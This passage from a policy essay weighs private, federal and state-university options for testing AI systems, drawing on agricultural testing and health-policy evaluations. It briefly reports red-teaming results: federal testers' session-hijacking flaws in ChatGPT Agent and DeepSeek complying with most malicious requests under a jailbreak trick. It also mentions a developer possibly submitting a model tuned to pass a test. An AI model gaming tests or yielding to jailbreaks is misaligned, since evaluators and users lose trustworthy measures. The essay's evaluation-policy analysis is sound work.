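4. When a developer needs an audit, the clearinghouse assigns an auditor to it.

The last step does the most for independence. Because the developer no longer awards the contract, an auditor can publish a harsh report without risking the developer's next audit. Having developers pay into a common fund would not achieve this alone, since they could still insist on their favorite firms.

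The weak point is that participation is voluntary. A developer that dislikes its assigned auditors might leave and stop paying fees, and the clearinghouse would know this when it made the assignments. A law could keep developers from leaving by requiring a yearly audit from an assigned auditor. Illinois requires a yearly audit but lets the developer choose the auditor. A state could also run its own assignment system and include university laboratories in the pool.

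### Federal testing

The federal government already tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI's supporters can point to three advantages that a state university would struggle to match.

Federal testers can have access to classified knowledge. To find out whether a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details are dangerous, and federal law keeps those details secret. A professor without a security clearance can't write the question or recognize a correct answer. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, announced a filter they had built together to separate dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. The agency could supply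 knowledge that Anthropic could not lawfully have collected. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, with biological weapons and with cyberattacks that only intelligence agencies have seen.

One test can also serve all fifty states. A frontier model has the same abilities in every state, so if each state tested whether it could help with pathogens, taxpayers would pay for the same work many times and the developer would answer the same requests from every tester. Cloud computing offers a precedent. A federal program called FedRAMP checks the security of cloud services, and a separate organization, GovRAMP, lets state and local governments reuse much of that work. Sharing tests saves less in procurement, because the results depend on each state's own records, rules and caseworkers.

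Federal testers also have influence with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. By OpenAI's account, federal testers later found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for the user. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an intruder take control of the session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Companies will listen to federal testers because the same government includes their largest potential customer and the agencies that control chip exports. But this cooperation is voluntary, and developers may offer it partly to prevent regulation.

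CAISI also works with federal purchasers, which extends the case for federal testing to procurement. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try and compare models from several developers. Measurements from such a platform would help a state choose between the same products.

### When federal priorities change

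The main objection to federal testing is that an administration can change the testing institute's mission without needing a vote in Congress, as happened with CAISI. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of that administration's AI policy. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute, dropping "safety" from its title, and gave it a mission centered on national security and American competitiveness. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

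The center kept testing, but its choice of subjects shifted. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published their tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The renamed center's best-known evaluation of 2025 covered models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The center found that when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. These results are useful to any state considering DeepSeek, but a state that wanted the same detail about an American chatbot's advice to teenagers could not require the center to provide it.

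A statute could make federal testing more secure, though perhaps less so than it once would have. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of commissions that Congress had meant to be independent. CAISI, which is part of a cabinet department, never had protection against such dismissals. The clearinghouse would also be vulnerable, because its neutrality would depend on the federal officials who oversee it.

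Newsom's office accuses the federal government of leaving companies to regulate themselves, and McNerney called it "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. Both men were promoting state legislation, but a state that relies on federal testing does need a plan in case that testing stops. Universities are also partly vulnerable to federal cuts because they receive federal research grants.

### Federally funded research centers

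One proposal is to make federal testing steadier by placing it in federally funded research and development centers. These are government-funded laboratories run by outside organizations, usually under agreements of up to five years that the sponsoring agency can renew. Federal purchasing rules give them access to sensitive government and company data that ordinary contractors would not see. In return, a center must act objectively and independently in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged position to compete with private firms.

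Universities run several federally funded research centers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology operates Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department, and Carnegie Mellon operates the Software Engineering Institute. Among public universities, the University of California manages Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and Iowa State University manages Ames National Laboratory. The Software Engineering Institute also has experience in computer security, a field closely related to AI evaluation. In 1988, after a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, the Defense Department set up a team there to coordinate the response to security flaws, and companies have sent it confidential reports ever since.

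These laboratories weaken the contrast between federal and university testing because they show that a university can keep secrets, employ permanent technical staff outside its academic departments, and work under strict conflict rules. But their first duty is to the federal sponsor, which sets the program and can restrict what they publish, and a state can hire one only if the sponsoring agreement allows it. A multi-year agreement would probably protect the staff from a sudden change of policy better than CAISI's position does, without protecting the choice of subjects.

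### Where the three positions part

All three positions accept that somebody other than the developer should test AI systems. They disagree on these points:

- What past institutions show. Supporters of private evaluators look to financial auditing and product testing, and supporters of federal testing to the national laboratories. Robbins and others who favor universities look to the agricultural experiment stations.
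- Whose money an evaluator can safely take. Private evaluators often live on developers' fees and rely on rules, or on a clearinghouse, to limit the effect. A federal center lives on appropriations. A public university mixes state money with grants and gifts, some of them from AI companies.
- Who has the people, computers and methods. Private evaluators have the most practice with frontier models and the federal government has the classified knowledge. Universities have the widest range of subject experts.
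- How the evaluator gets into a closed model. Private evaluators and CAISI have relied mainly on agreements with developers. A state might compel access for its university, if federal law leaves it room to do so.
- Who can bury an unwelcome result. A private evaluator has to worry about its client and a federal center about the administration. A state university has to worry about its own state.

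## What agricultural experiment stations and extension services show

American states have tested farm products for about 150 years, often at universities, and Robbins and other supporters of university testing take that history as their model. It involves at least three kinds of institutions with different jobs. An agricultural experiment station is a publicly funded laboratory, usually at a land-grant university, which Congress has supported since 1862 to teach, do research and serve the public. Many stations tested commercial products alongside their research. A state chemist enforces labeling laws by checking, for example, whether a bag of fertilizer contains what its seller promised, and acting against the seller if it doesn't. Cooperative extension sends agents to advise farmers and other residents but is not responsible for testing products.

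### The first station

Nineteenth-century farmers could not tell by looking at fertilizer whether it would feed a crop, and some sellers took advantage of this. Chemists could find out by analyzing it. According to *The Nation's First Agricultural Experiment Station* (Magnarelli, 2006), Samuel W. Johnson, who taught agricultural chemistry at Yale, wanted a publicly funded station near a university but not part of one. Connecticut opened the station in 1875.

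Accounts differ on where the station began. Yale Alumni Magazine places its early years at Yale's Sheffield Scientific School. The Connecticut Board of Agriculture's *Handbook of Connecticut Agriculture*, from about 1900, gives a fuller account and puts the first site at Wesleyan University in Middletown. The legislature gave Wesleyan $700 a quarter for two years, the university lent its laboratories, and Orange Judd, a farm-magazine editor who had studied there, added $1,000. The New Haven Preservation Trust also names Wesleyan, though it dates the law to 1874. In 1877 the legislature replaced this trial with a permanent, independent state institution in New Haven. Sheffield lent it rooms rent-free for six years, so the Yale account seems to describe the second site.

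The founding example is therefore an imperfect precedent for using public universities. Connecticut's station was first hosted by two private universities, and from 1877 it was a state agency. Around 1900 the governor presided over its board. Its chemists used Yale's libraries, but the station had no official connection with the university, and it was still an independent agency when Magnarelli wrote. A state that copied Connecticut exactly would put its AI laboratory in an independent state agency near a university.

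Federal money pushed most states to place their experiment stations at universities. The Hatch Act of 1887 gave each state $15,000 a year for agricultural research and directed the money to land-grant colleges, according to NCpedia's *Agricultural Experiment Stations*. Two years later, North Carolina transferred its station to the state's new agricultural college. Connecticut split the grant and gave half to the New Haven station.

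Extension came later, to bring research to farmers who would otherwise not hear about it. Some colleges and counties had already begun hiring people to do this when the Smith-Lever Act of 1914 turned their efforts into a national service with federal, state and county funding. The act charged extension with spreading "useful and practical information" on farming and home economics, and with encouraging people to apply it. One purpose of the act, according to the National Research Council's *Colleges of Agriculture at the Land Grant Universities* (1996), was to get the system running in large states with few people.

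### How fertilizer control worked

The details varied from state to state, but fertilizer control usually followed the same steps.

1. The seller registered each brand. Under a bill in Maine in 1887, Maine Legislature's *An Act to regulate the sale and analysis of Commercial Fertilizers*, anyone selling fertilizer at more than $10 a ton had to register its name or trademark with the college's experiment station.
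2. An inspector took a sample from the goods on sale. Connecticut's station could sample any lot in a dealer's possession, which made it hard for a manufacturer to prepare a special batch for the test.
3. A chemist measured the nutrients, chiefly nitrogen, phosphoric acid and potash, and compared them with the percentages on the label. Connecticut required at least one analysis of every brand each year.
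4. The laboratory published the results by brand. Connecticut's sent at least two copies of its bulletins to every post office in the state.

Some states made the results easier to use. A law in the Maryland State Archives required the state agricultural college to publish its analyses at least twice a year and to give each fertilizer an approximate value in dollars per ton. The college set the scale for these values after consulting officials in neighboring states. A farmer who knew no chemistry could then compare the value with the price.

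Sellers paid for much of this. Another law in the Maryland State Archives charged them $10 a brand plus 10 cents for every ton sold, based on a sworn sales statement. Clemson University's *History of Fertilizer* says that South Carolina began taxing fertilizer at 25 cents a ton in 1879, and that from 1890 the tax paid for testing at what is now Clemson. This kind of tax avoids much of the trouble with private auditors, because the seller owes the same amount regardless of the test results and cannot choose a different laboratory.

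Connecticut's experiment station published its findings but prosecuted nobody. It reported adulterated food to the state's dairy commissioner, who brought the charges, and its chemists testified in court if the commissioner needed them. The Connecticut Board of Agriculture credited constant inspection with practically driving fraudulent fertilizer out of the state. The board was a state body praising a state laboratory, and it gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because sellers of fraudulent fertilizer had good reason to leave once their brands appeared in a bulletin at every post office.

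Other states put testing and enforcement in the same office, and some of those offices are still at universities. The Office of Indiana State Chemist, at Purdue University, administers the state's laws on fertilizer, animal feed, seed and pesticides. Its inspectors draw samples, its laboratory analyzes them, and the office can order a seller to stop selling a product. Indiana's example shows that a university can do routine regulatory work. But the office has powers and duties set by statute and permanent staff to carry them out, so it has little in common with a university research center that tests AI models only when a grant allows it.

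### Nebraska's tractor tests

Nebraska went further than the fertilizer laws by requiring a university test before a tractor could be sold. In 1916 a farmer named Wilmot Crozier bought a Ford tractor from a Minneapolis company that was unrelated to Henry Ford and was trading on an engineer's surname. The tractor kept breaking down, and so did its replacement. After he finally found one that worked, Crozier wondered how to "induce all tractor companies to tell the truth", according to his recollection in History Nebraska's *Wilmot F. Crozier and Tractor Testing in Nebraska*. He won a seat in the state legislature and wrote a bill with Senator Charles Warner. L. W. Chase, chair of the University of Nebraska's agricultural engineering department, helped them, according to the Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory (2020).

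The bill passed almost unanimously in March 1919. A month later the tractor makers' trade association asked the US Department of Agriculture to run tests, perhaps because one federal test would be easier to comply with than a different test in every farm state. The agriculture committee in Congress refused, saying that testing tractors was not a proper job for a federal agency (*The Nebraska Tractor Test Law, 1919-1927*, Gas Engine Magazine, 1970). Some manufacturers wanted to challenge the Nebraska law in court but dropped the idea after the university's engineers met them and explained what the tests would involve.

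Under the law, nobody could sell a tractor model in Nebraska without a permit. To get one, a manufacturer had to submit a tractor for testing and maintain a parts depot in the state. A board of three engineers from the university's faculty set the test procedures and compared the results with the manufacturer's published claims. The State Railway Commission, not the university, issued the permit, but only if the board certified that the tractor had met those claims.

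The engineers first considered having the tractors plow, but that might have meant plowing up the campus, so they connected each tractor by belt to a dynamometer, a machine that measures power. They ran it at its advertised load for two hours, then at varying loads, then at its maximum for an hour, and recorded how much fuel it burned. The tractor also pulled a specially built load car on a half-mile cinder track for ten hours at its rated pull. Finally, the engineers increased the load until the wheels slipped.

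*Nebraska Tractor Tests* (1921) reports that manufacturers applied to test 103 tractors in the first season and submitted 68. Of those, 39 went through unaltered and 29 were changed. Gas Engine Magazine gives consistent figures, reporting that manufacturers withdrew 35 applications before submitting a tractor and three more after preliminary tests, which left 65 completed tests. Some advertisements had quoted a theoretical pull that no farmer could get in a field. Other companies did not know how powerful their own tractors were and had repeated what their parts suppliers told them. A company that sells a state agency a chatbot built on another developer's model may likewise not know how well it performs and may be repeating the developer's claims.

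The laboratory's own history credits the law with eliminating disreputable manufacturers, and adds that a tractor without a successful Nebraska test became hard to sell in other states too. The average work tractors did per gallon of fuel rose by about 30% between 1920 and 1927. But engineers were learning to build better tractors anyway, and the Depression later removed many weak companies, so it is hard to say how much the tests contributed. The evidence that testing helped is a little better for noise. The laboratory began measuring it in 1971 after farmers asked, and manufacturers started competing to build quieter tractors as soon as the figures appeared.

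Manufacturers also paid for the testing. A senator told the Nebraska Legislature (1986) that the testing program was funded by fees and received no money from the state's general fund. Another estimated that testing a large four-wheel-drive tractor might cost $14,000 or $15,000. The fees go into a dedicated university fund under Nebraska Revised Statutes' *Tractor model tests; fees; University of Nebraska Tractor Test Cash Fund* (2026). For decades, manufacturers could not choose a more lenient laboratory, because only the university's tests satisfied the law.

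A company could, however, choose not to sell in Nebraska. Farm Show reported that dealers there sold 1,325 tractors in 1986, about 1.2% of the national total, and that some companies decided such a small market did not justify a fee of about $10,000 per tractor. Companies that sold abroad also had to meet the test codes of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Nebraska responded in 1986 by accepting results from OECD test stations.

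In 2012 Nebraska's legislature voted 46–0 to raise the threshold for compulsory tractor testing from 40 to 100 horsepower. The bill's sponsor, Senator Tom Carlson, argued that the state's dealers were losing sales to other states, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Change to mandatory tractor permitting advances*. Manufacturers can still choose to have smaller tractors approved, and have some reason to, because buyers of unapproved ones lose a sales-tax exemption, as Carlson (2012) explained in *Introducer's Statement of Intent*.

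The law is narrower now but still in force. The state's agriculture department issues the permits, and under Nebraska Revised Statutes' *Tractor model test results; board; duties* (2019) the board must recommend refusing a permit if it finds any of the manufacturer's representations false. A manufacturer can get a temporary permit to sell a tractor before it is tested. If the tractor then falls short, Nebraska Revised Statutes' *Current tractor model; testing required; application; procedure* requires the manufacturer to notify every buyer in the state and either bring the tractor up to specification or compensate the buyer. The manufacturer cannot avoid this duty by changing its advertisements. A similar rule would suit AI products, which developers release much faster than anyone can test them.

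The laboratory has had close ties with the industry. One of its chief engineers, Carlton Zink, left in 1943 for Firestone and later worked at Deere, the tractor maker. Roger Hoy came from Deere to become the laboratory's director in 2006. These ties did not visibly damage the laboratory's reputation. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Tractor testing to continue*, Hoy said in 2007 that some manufacturers wanted Nebraska's law made federal. It probably helps that measuring horsepower requires few judgment calls. An AI evaluator has to make many more, including which questions to ask and what counts as a harmful answer, and past or future employers could influence each one.

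### Whom the universities served

The best-known attack on public universities for serving an industry is the activist Jim Hightower's *Hard Tomatoes, Hard Times* (1972), which charged that land-grant colleges, experiment stations and extension had used public money to help agribusiness while neglecting small farmers, farmworkers and the rural poor. One of his examples was a tomato-harvesting machine developed at the University of California, along with tomatoes tough enough for it to pick. The machine saved large growers money and eliminated many farmworkers' jobs. Farmworkers and small-farm advocates sued the university over such research in 1979, but lost on appeal ten years later.

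Hightower's main complaint was about the choice of research, so he did not need to show that any laboratory had faked a result. An AI center could likewise publish only honest tests but spend most of its time on problems that interest developers and never test the chatbot that handles food-stamp applications. Rules against conflicts of interest would not catch this, since no finding would be biased. A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring tests by law, as Connecticut did when it required an analysis of every fertilizer brand.

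Private money has remained important. Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group, calculated in 2012 that private donors provided nearly a quarter of the funding for agricultural research at land-grant universities. Those donors included foundations and growers' associations as well as companies, so agribusiness paid less than that. But companies may have more influence than their share of the funding suggests, because a company that pays for one project can benefit from a laboratory and salaries that taxpayers already fund.

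Defenders point to the returns. The National Research Council reviewed studies of how public spending on extension affected farm productivity and found estimated rates of return from about 20% to 110%. The range is wide enough to make any single figure doubtful, but even the lowest estimate was substantial. Higher productivity also tends to make food cheaper, which helps people who don't farm. These benefits don't fully answer Hightower's question about how the gains were shared. The council noted that many large farms could do their own applied research and buy advice from consultants, and it saw room for extension to do more for people who could not pay.

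Congress provides a smaller share of extension's money than it once did. Federal funds made up 42% of extension's budget in the mid-1970s and 29% in 1995, according to the council, and about 18% in 2024. Total spending, in 2020 dollars, stayed between $3.0 billion and $3.4 billion a year from the 1970s until about 2008 and has since fallen to $2.8 billion or $2.9 billion. The number of professional staff fell from about 17,000 in 1980 to 13,300 in 2010. The recent spending totals are estimates based on staff counts, because nobody has kept complete national accounts since the mid-1990s.

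States and counties have kept paying, probably because most of the benefit stays within their borders. The council warned that states tend to underfund programs whose benefits cross state lines. This warning applies much more to tests of frontier models and popular chatbots than to tests of a state's own software.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Fertilizer is much easier to test than an AI model. The contents of a sack change little between the factory and the field, so farmers could learn most of what they needed to know about a brand from one or two samples a year. But a developer can alter a chatbot overnight without renaming it, and even the same version may give different answers to the same question. An AI model's score also depends partly on the tester's skill, whereas two chemists who analyze one fertilizer sample by the same method should get nearly the same figure.

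Yet the first station opened before there were agreed methods. State and federal chemists founded the Association of Official Agricultural Chemists in 1884 to settle on common ways of analyzing fertilizer, nine years after Connecticut began testing it. Connecticut's chemists also devised some of their own equipment, including some for measuring nitrogen. The lack of agreed tests for AI is therefore a reason to begin with narrow claims, such as how often a fraud-detection tool flags an honest claimant, rather than a good reason to wait. The chemists did have one large advantage, because everyone knew what nitrogen was, while there is no such agreement on what it means for a model to be safe.

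Tractor testing was easier to start because the agricultural engineers' society had adopted a code of test procedures by 1917, two years before Nebraska passed its law. A legislature that made a permit depend on an AI safety test today would be asking its university to both invent and enforce the test.

Even a perfect chemical analysis was only an indirect measure of a fertilizer's value to the farmer. A label could state the nitrogen content correctly even if crops could barely use that form of nitrogen. Connecticut's station spent six years growing plants in pots to learn how much the different forms helped them. Similarly, a vendor's accuracy score may be correct but poorly predict how the product will perform on a state's own cases.

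The station's brand-by-brand reports are the closest precedent for consumer testing. The laboratory obtained products that any customer could buy, analyzed them and published the results under the brand's name, without asking the manufacturer's permission. A university could do the same with chatbots if it tested the version that customers get. In one case, the Nebraska laboratory rejected a tractor whose intake parts had been polished, and the company had to submit another and pay a second fee, according to Farm Collector. A developer might likewise submit a model tuned for the test.

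Procurement testing is more like the state chemist's work. The vendor's promises in the contract serve as the label, and the tester runs the product to see whether it meets them. As the customer, a state can refuse to sign until the vendor states an error rate specific enough to check, an advantage it lacks as a regulator. It could also copy the tonnage tax by charging every AI vendor a small percentage of its state contracts to fund the laboratory.

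Agriculture offers no close precedent for frontier testing. The nearest is Nebraska's tractor law, which required testing before sale, but the engineers were checking claims about power and fuel, not looking for dangers that the manufacturer might not know about. They also received a complete tractor, while a thorough test of a closed model requires a version without its safeguards. Finally, Nebraska could withhold a permit, whereas none of the three state AI laws makes a model's release depend on passing a test. A university that relied on those laws would therefore have much less leverage than Nebraska's engineers did.

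Extension doesn't resemble any of these kinds of testing, and current plans for it have little to do with evaluation. In January 2026 SeedAI, a nonprofit that promotes readiness for AI, brought about 100 people from government, industry and universities to a workshop in Washington. The resulting report, *AI-Ready America*, recommends paying for more extension staff, training and equipment. It also recommends that the US Department of Agriculture and the National Science Foundation jointly fund AI training for county agents, who would then help residents learn to use AI. The report mentions testing briefly, in a proposal for shared computing centers that land-grant universities and other public institutions could host.

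The workshop's case for extension is that people trust its agents. They already work in nearly every county, and farmers listen to them partly because they have no commercial ties. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a federal program sent nearly $10 million through 72 land-grant universities for vaccine outreach and reached 20 million people, according to SeedAI. A similar program could tell people which chatbots give poor advice about medicines, if somebody had tested the chatbots. Agents could also send residents' complaints to the testers, who might otherwise not think to ask about them.

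But the workshop wants extension agents to speed up the adoption of AI, and an agent whose program measures success by new users has a conflict of interest when a test goes badly. Extension has also begun to offer its own AI chatbot, ExtensionBot, built on more than 360,000 extension publications, and someone outside extension should test it.

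## How states already commission evaluations from universities

States also pay universities to evaluate medical treatments, insurance proposals and their own health programs. This work is closer to AI evaluation than fertilizer analysis was, because the findings depend more on judgment and a company or an official often stands to lose from them.

### California's reviews of insurance bills

Legislators often propose bills that would make health insurers cover a particular treatment. The treatment's makers tend to support such a bill, insurers tend to oppose it, and each side presents its own figures. In 2002 California's legislature asked the University of California for an analysis it could use instead of those figures, which led to the California Health Benefits Review Program (CHBRP).

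The current statute, which CHBRP (2025) reproduces, asks the university to report on whether the treatment works and how the bill would affect public health, premiums, and other costs. An actuary or someone with similar expertise has to estimate the costs. The university should send the analysis to the legislature's committees within 60 days of a request, unless the two sides agree on another schedule, and post it online. The statute "requests" all this rather than ordering it, presumably because the state constitution gives the university so much self-government.

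Sixty days is very fast by academic standards, but it is feasible because the analysts review existing studies and model the costs instead of running their own trials.

Each year two state regulators fund the program by charging health plans and insurers a fee that covers the university's costs, up to a total of $3.2 million. As with the old fertilizer fees, companies cannot use the payment to influence the findings. The program does depend on the legislature, because its authority expires in July 2033 unless lawmakers renew it.

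The law also requests that the university bar anyone with a material financial interest from working on an analysis. According to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, this includes people who consult for an organization that the bill would affect. The rule does not cover the university's own conflicts of interest. The University of California has a stake in many of the bills because it runs large hospitals, which earn money from treatments that insurers cover. If a state copied this rule for AI evaluations, it would not cover the conflict of a university that takes gifts from an AI company.

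It is harder to say whether legislators act on the reports. They have reauthorized the program nine times, most recently in 2025, which suggests that they find it useful, but a committee can value an analysis and still vote against what it implies.

Another group at the same university provides better evidence. *Supporting the Needs of State Health Policy Makers Through University Partnerships* (Heller, Hoffman and Bindman, 2014) describes a machine that dispenses medicines at home. Lobbyists had convinced California legislators that it would save $140 million a year by preventing medication errors, and the legislature made it a benefit under Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes. The state's Medicaid agency then asked the California Medicaid Research Institute, at the university's San Francisco campus, for a quick check. The institute reviewed studies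 of such devices and reworked the cost model. It concluded that the state would probably face substantial new costs, and that savings from fewer emergency visits and hospital stays would not offset them. Medicaid officials used the analysis to get the law repealed.

Two of the article's three authors ran the institute, so they were describing their own success. The finding also suited the agency that had requested it, which would have had to pay for the machines. Still, a university team refuted a vendor's savings claim that had already persuaded a legislature, and it did so without access to the vendor's secrets. Requesting the evaluation before the vote would have cost less.

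### Oregon's drug reviews

The Drug Effectiveness Review Project, at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), compares drugs that treat the same condition. A manufacturer can often win federal approval by showing that its drug works better than a placebo, but a Medicaid program can't tell from that evidence whether an expensive drug is better than a cheap one. After leaving office as governor of Oregon in 2003, John Kitzhaber founded the center that runs the project.

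Fifteen states and a Canadian agency joined in the first year, according to the Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). In the report, Idaho's Medicaid pharmacy director recalls that the states "banded together" because they felt drug companies were driving the business, with massive investment in drugs that did patients little or no good.

The member agencies pool their money to pay for the reviews, so the project works for drug buyers rather than drug makers. Researchers at OHSU wrote many of the reviews, and the project also pays a team at the University of North Carolina, which has reviewed drugs for conditions including asthma and Alzheimer's disease (UNC Sheps Center's *Drug Effectiveness Review Project (DERP)*). A state can also commission a review on its own. The Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, described an early plan for 25 reviews by September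 2006, of which three states had independently commissioned 12. The project planned to update each review every six months, a schedule that would also suit evaluations of chatbots.

One review found that the drugs in the most commonly prescribed group of antidepressants worked about equally well but varied in price, and some states then began covering the cheapest first. OHSU leaves such decisions to the states. It says that the reports are not guidelines and do not endorse any drug, and KFF's *The Use of Oregon’s Evidence-Based Reviews for Medicaid Pharmacy Policies* describes how Washington, Wyoming, Minnesota and North Carolina used them differently. Leaving the decisions to states helps protect the reviewers' independence, because the reviewers have no purchasing policy of their own to defend.

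A sister project reviews devices and procedures. Oklahoma's Medicaid agency asked it about a pump that delivers the drug terbutaline to prevent premature labor. As Heller and colleagues recount, the reviewers found that the pump had little effect and carried substantial risks. Manufacturers then presented more studies, which the reviewers judged poor in quality. The agency used the reviewers' findings to persuade the legislature not to require Medicaid to cover the pump.

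Drug makers object to reviews of this kind because patients differ. Two antidepressants may do equally well on average while one works much better for a particular person. A review may also find no difference between two drugs only because nobody has run a good trial comparing them. These are fair points about method, and a state should let doctors ask for exceptions, but they are weak reasons to rely on the manufacturer's own account.

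Pooled funding makes it harder to publish reviews openly. OHSU's *DERP Reports* lists a 2017 review of long-acting insulins as available only to members. If every state could read the reviews for free, fewer would have reason to pay for them. States that pooled money to test benefits software would face the same problem. California's levy avoids it because insurers have to pay no matter who reads the analysis.

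### University evaluations of Medicaid experiments

States also pay universities to evaluate the states' own Medicaid experiments. Under Section 1115 of the Social Security Act, the federal government can waive Medicaid's rules so that a state can try a new approach, and the state must then have the experiment evaluated. Texas gave Texas A&M's School of Public Health more than $5 million to evaluate one such program through 2023, the second time it had hired the school, according to the university's *School of Public Health to serve as statewide evaluator of Medicaid waiver*.

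By 2013, 14 states had formal health policy partnerships with universities, and program evaluation made up about a third of the projects. A state agency can sign an agreement with a public university without the procurement process required for a private institution, but this doesn't guarantee speed. Directors told Heller and colleagues that projects under six months were difficult when each needed its own contract. Six of the nine partnerships with an overarching agreement said they could complete a short project easily. Most also had to negotiate access to data project by project, which caused long delays.

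Some of these universities help run the programs they evaluate. The Hilltop Institute, at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, calculates what the state pays its Medicaid health plans and also conducts the program's annual evaluation, according to *Innovative Solutions for State Medicaid Programs to Leverage Their Data*. The institute has worked with the state since 1994 and must know the program well, but it is also reviewing at least some of its own work.

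The record of these evaluations is poor. GAO's *Medicaid Demonstrations* (2018) examined eight states' experiments, when such programs took up about a third of federal Medicaid spending, or $109 billion a year. Massachusetts was paying seven hospitals up to $690 million in incentives to improve care and cut costs. Five years after approval, its evaluation described the hospitals' projects but drew no conclusions about whether the payments had worked. Arkansas was buying private insurance for more than 200,000 people, partly so that they wouldn't lose coverage when their incomes changed. Its evaluation did not report whether they had kept their coverage.

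Other results came late. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, did not require a final report until after an experiment expired, and it kept renewing the experiments. Maryland's final report was not due until June 2023, seven years after its interim one. States also spent very little on evaluations. New York's evaluation of a program with a $12.8 billion spending limit cost $3.9 million, or about three cents for every $100 of that limit.

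GAO did not single out universities, and most of these faults came from deadlines, budgets and missing data, which would hamper any evaluator. MACPAC, a commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, identified another cause in *Improving the Quality and Timeliness of Section 1115 Demonstration Evaluations* (2020). It found that states fund and direct their own evaluations, and that the budget often reflects what legislators will spend rather than what the study requires.

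States also tend to bring in the evaluator too late. Arkansas removed people from Medicaid for failing to meet a work requirement before federal officials had approved a plan to evaluate the policy. A state can run a randomized study only if it decides who will be subject to a new rule before the rule takes effect. CMS now recommends that states bring in evaluators early, ideally before a program starts.

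The unpublished results GAO complained about came from evaluations that the federal government had commissioned from contractors. By October 2017, CMS had received 15 short reports on the states' progress, some of them two years old, and had released none. The states' own publication record was also bad, though it improved. *Transparency and Accountability of Medicaid Section 1115 Waiver Demonstration Programs* (Lopez, Silvestri and Ross, 2020) found only 6 of the 126 annual reports expected for 2011 to 2013, but 54 of 93 for 2016 to 2018, after new federal rules and guidance. Of those 54, 20 were evaluations, of which 18 gave results but only nine stated conclusions. A duty to publish helps, but someone has to enforce it and specify what a report must contain.

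CMS has since required a final report at the end of each approval period and adopted a policy for releasing federal findings. According to GAO, CMS still had no written criteria as of February 2025 for when a state may do a lighter evaluation.

### Testing an AI system in use

A state that buys an AI system needs to know whether results are better than they would have been without it, which is much the same question that Medicaid evaluators try to answer. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that the usual AI tests cannot answer it. A benchmark may show that a tool identifies the right patients for a treatment, but whether patients get healthier also depends on whether doctors follow the tool's advice and how it fits into their work.

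The proposed methods come from public administration. An agency would first pilot the system on a small scale. If the system is high-stakes, the agency would then run a randomized trial, choosing at random which cases or workers get the system, so that any later difference between the groups is probably due to it.

Their main example is a trial in Colorado, where the state's labor department, the US Department of Labor and Stanford's RegLab tested a generative AI system that helps staff establish the facts in benefits claims. Reviewers liked the system, and the results looked better than the department's past figures. But when the researchers compared staff who had the tool with a control group, they found no time savings, the benefit they had set out to test. The system may have made different reviewers' work more consistent, which could be worth paying for. A department that relied on staff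 feedback and past figures would probably have bought the tool in the mistaken belief that it saved time. Ho directs RegLab and has an interest in promoting such trials, though someone choosing an example only to promote them would be unlikely to pick this result.

Once a system is in general use, the agency needs regular quality checks because the system and the cases can change. Staff might re-examine a random sample of decisions, including some made without the AI for comparison. Ho and colleagues warn that agencies can turn these checks into paperwork by choosing easy measures. The Department of Homeland Security reported beating every target for a system that selects travelers and cargo for inspection. The targets included uptime and the value of narcotics seized, but not the system's accuracy or how often it flagged innocent people.

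They see two main obstacles to doing this properly, independence and resources. The US Treasury employs more than 100,000 people, of whom fewer than five work full time on evaluation. A small federal office that had completed over 120 evaluations for other agencies since 2015 no longer exists. The authors would like foundations to create an AI counterpart to MDRC, a nonprofit that the Ford Foundation and federal agencies set up in the 1970s to run rigorous trials of social programs. Although they all work at a university, they chose an independent nonprofit as their model, which counts against giving the job to universities.

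An agency also needs the legal right to test what it buys. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that an AI startup invited to become one of its first academic customers. The license forbade any "test or review" of the system. The school nearly signed it, despite having experts in AI governance and a standing AI committee. It got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations, which suggests that either the school had more bargaining power than it realized or the clause was boilerplate the company didn't much care about.

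Federal guidance now tells agencies to keep the right to test the AI they buy, but it doesn't bind states, and a later administration could withdraw it. One proposal is for Congress to make clauses that restrict testing unenforceable in federal contracts for systems that affect people's rights or safety. A state legislature could do the same for its own contracts. It should probably include its universities' contracts too, because a university that accepted such a clause in a campus license might no longer be able to test the product for the state.

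### What carries over to AI

Most of these arrangements would work for procurement testing, because the state has the case records, employs the caseworkers and decides when a system goes live. In the earlier example of a tool that flags fraudulent unemployment claims, the labor department could sign a standing agreement with a university that had no part in building the tool. They would agree on the design of a trial before the tool screened any real claims. For a few months, the tool would screen a random selection of claims. The university would compare how often honest claimants in the screened and unscreened groups lost their benefits or had to wait for them. It would publish its report within 60 days and before the department decided whether to renew the contract. If a levy on vendors funded the work, the university would not have to ask the department for money each year.

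Testing frontier models is much less like this work. Oregon's reviewers could draw on published trials, which exist largely because drug makers must run trials to get federal approval. The state AI laws require no comparable trials before a model's release, so a review of the literature on a new model would rely heavily on its developer's own account.

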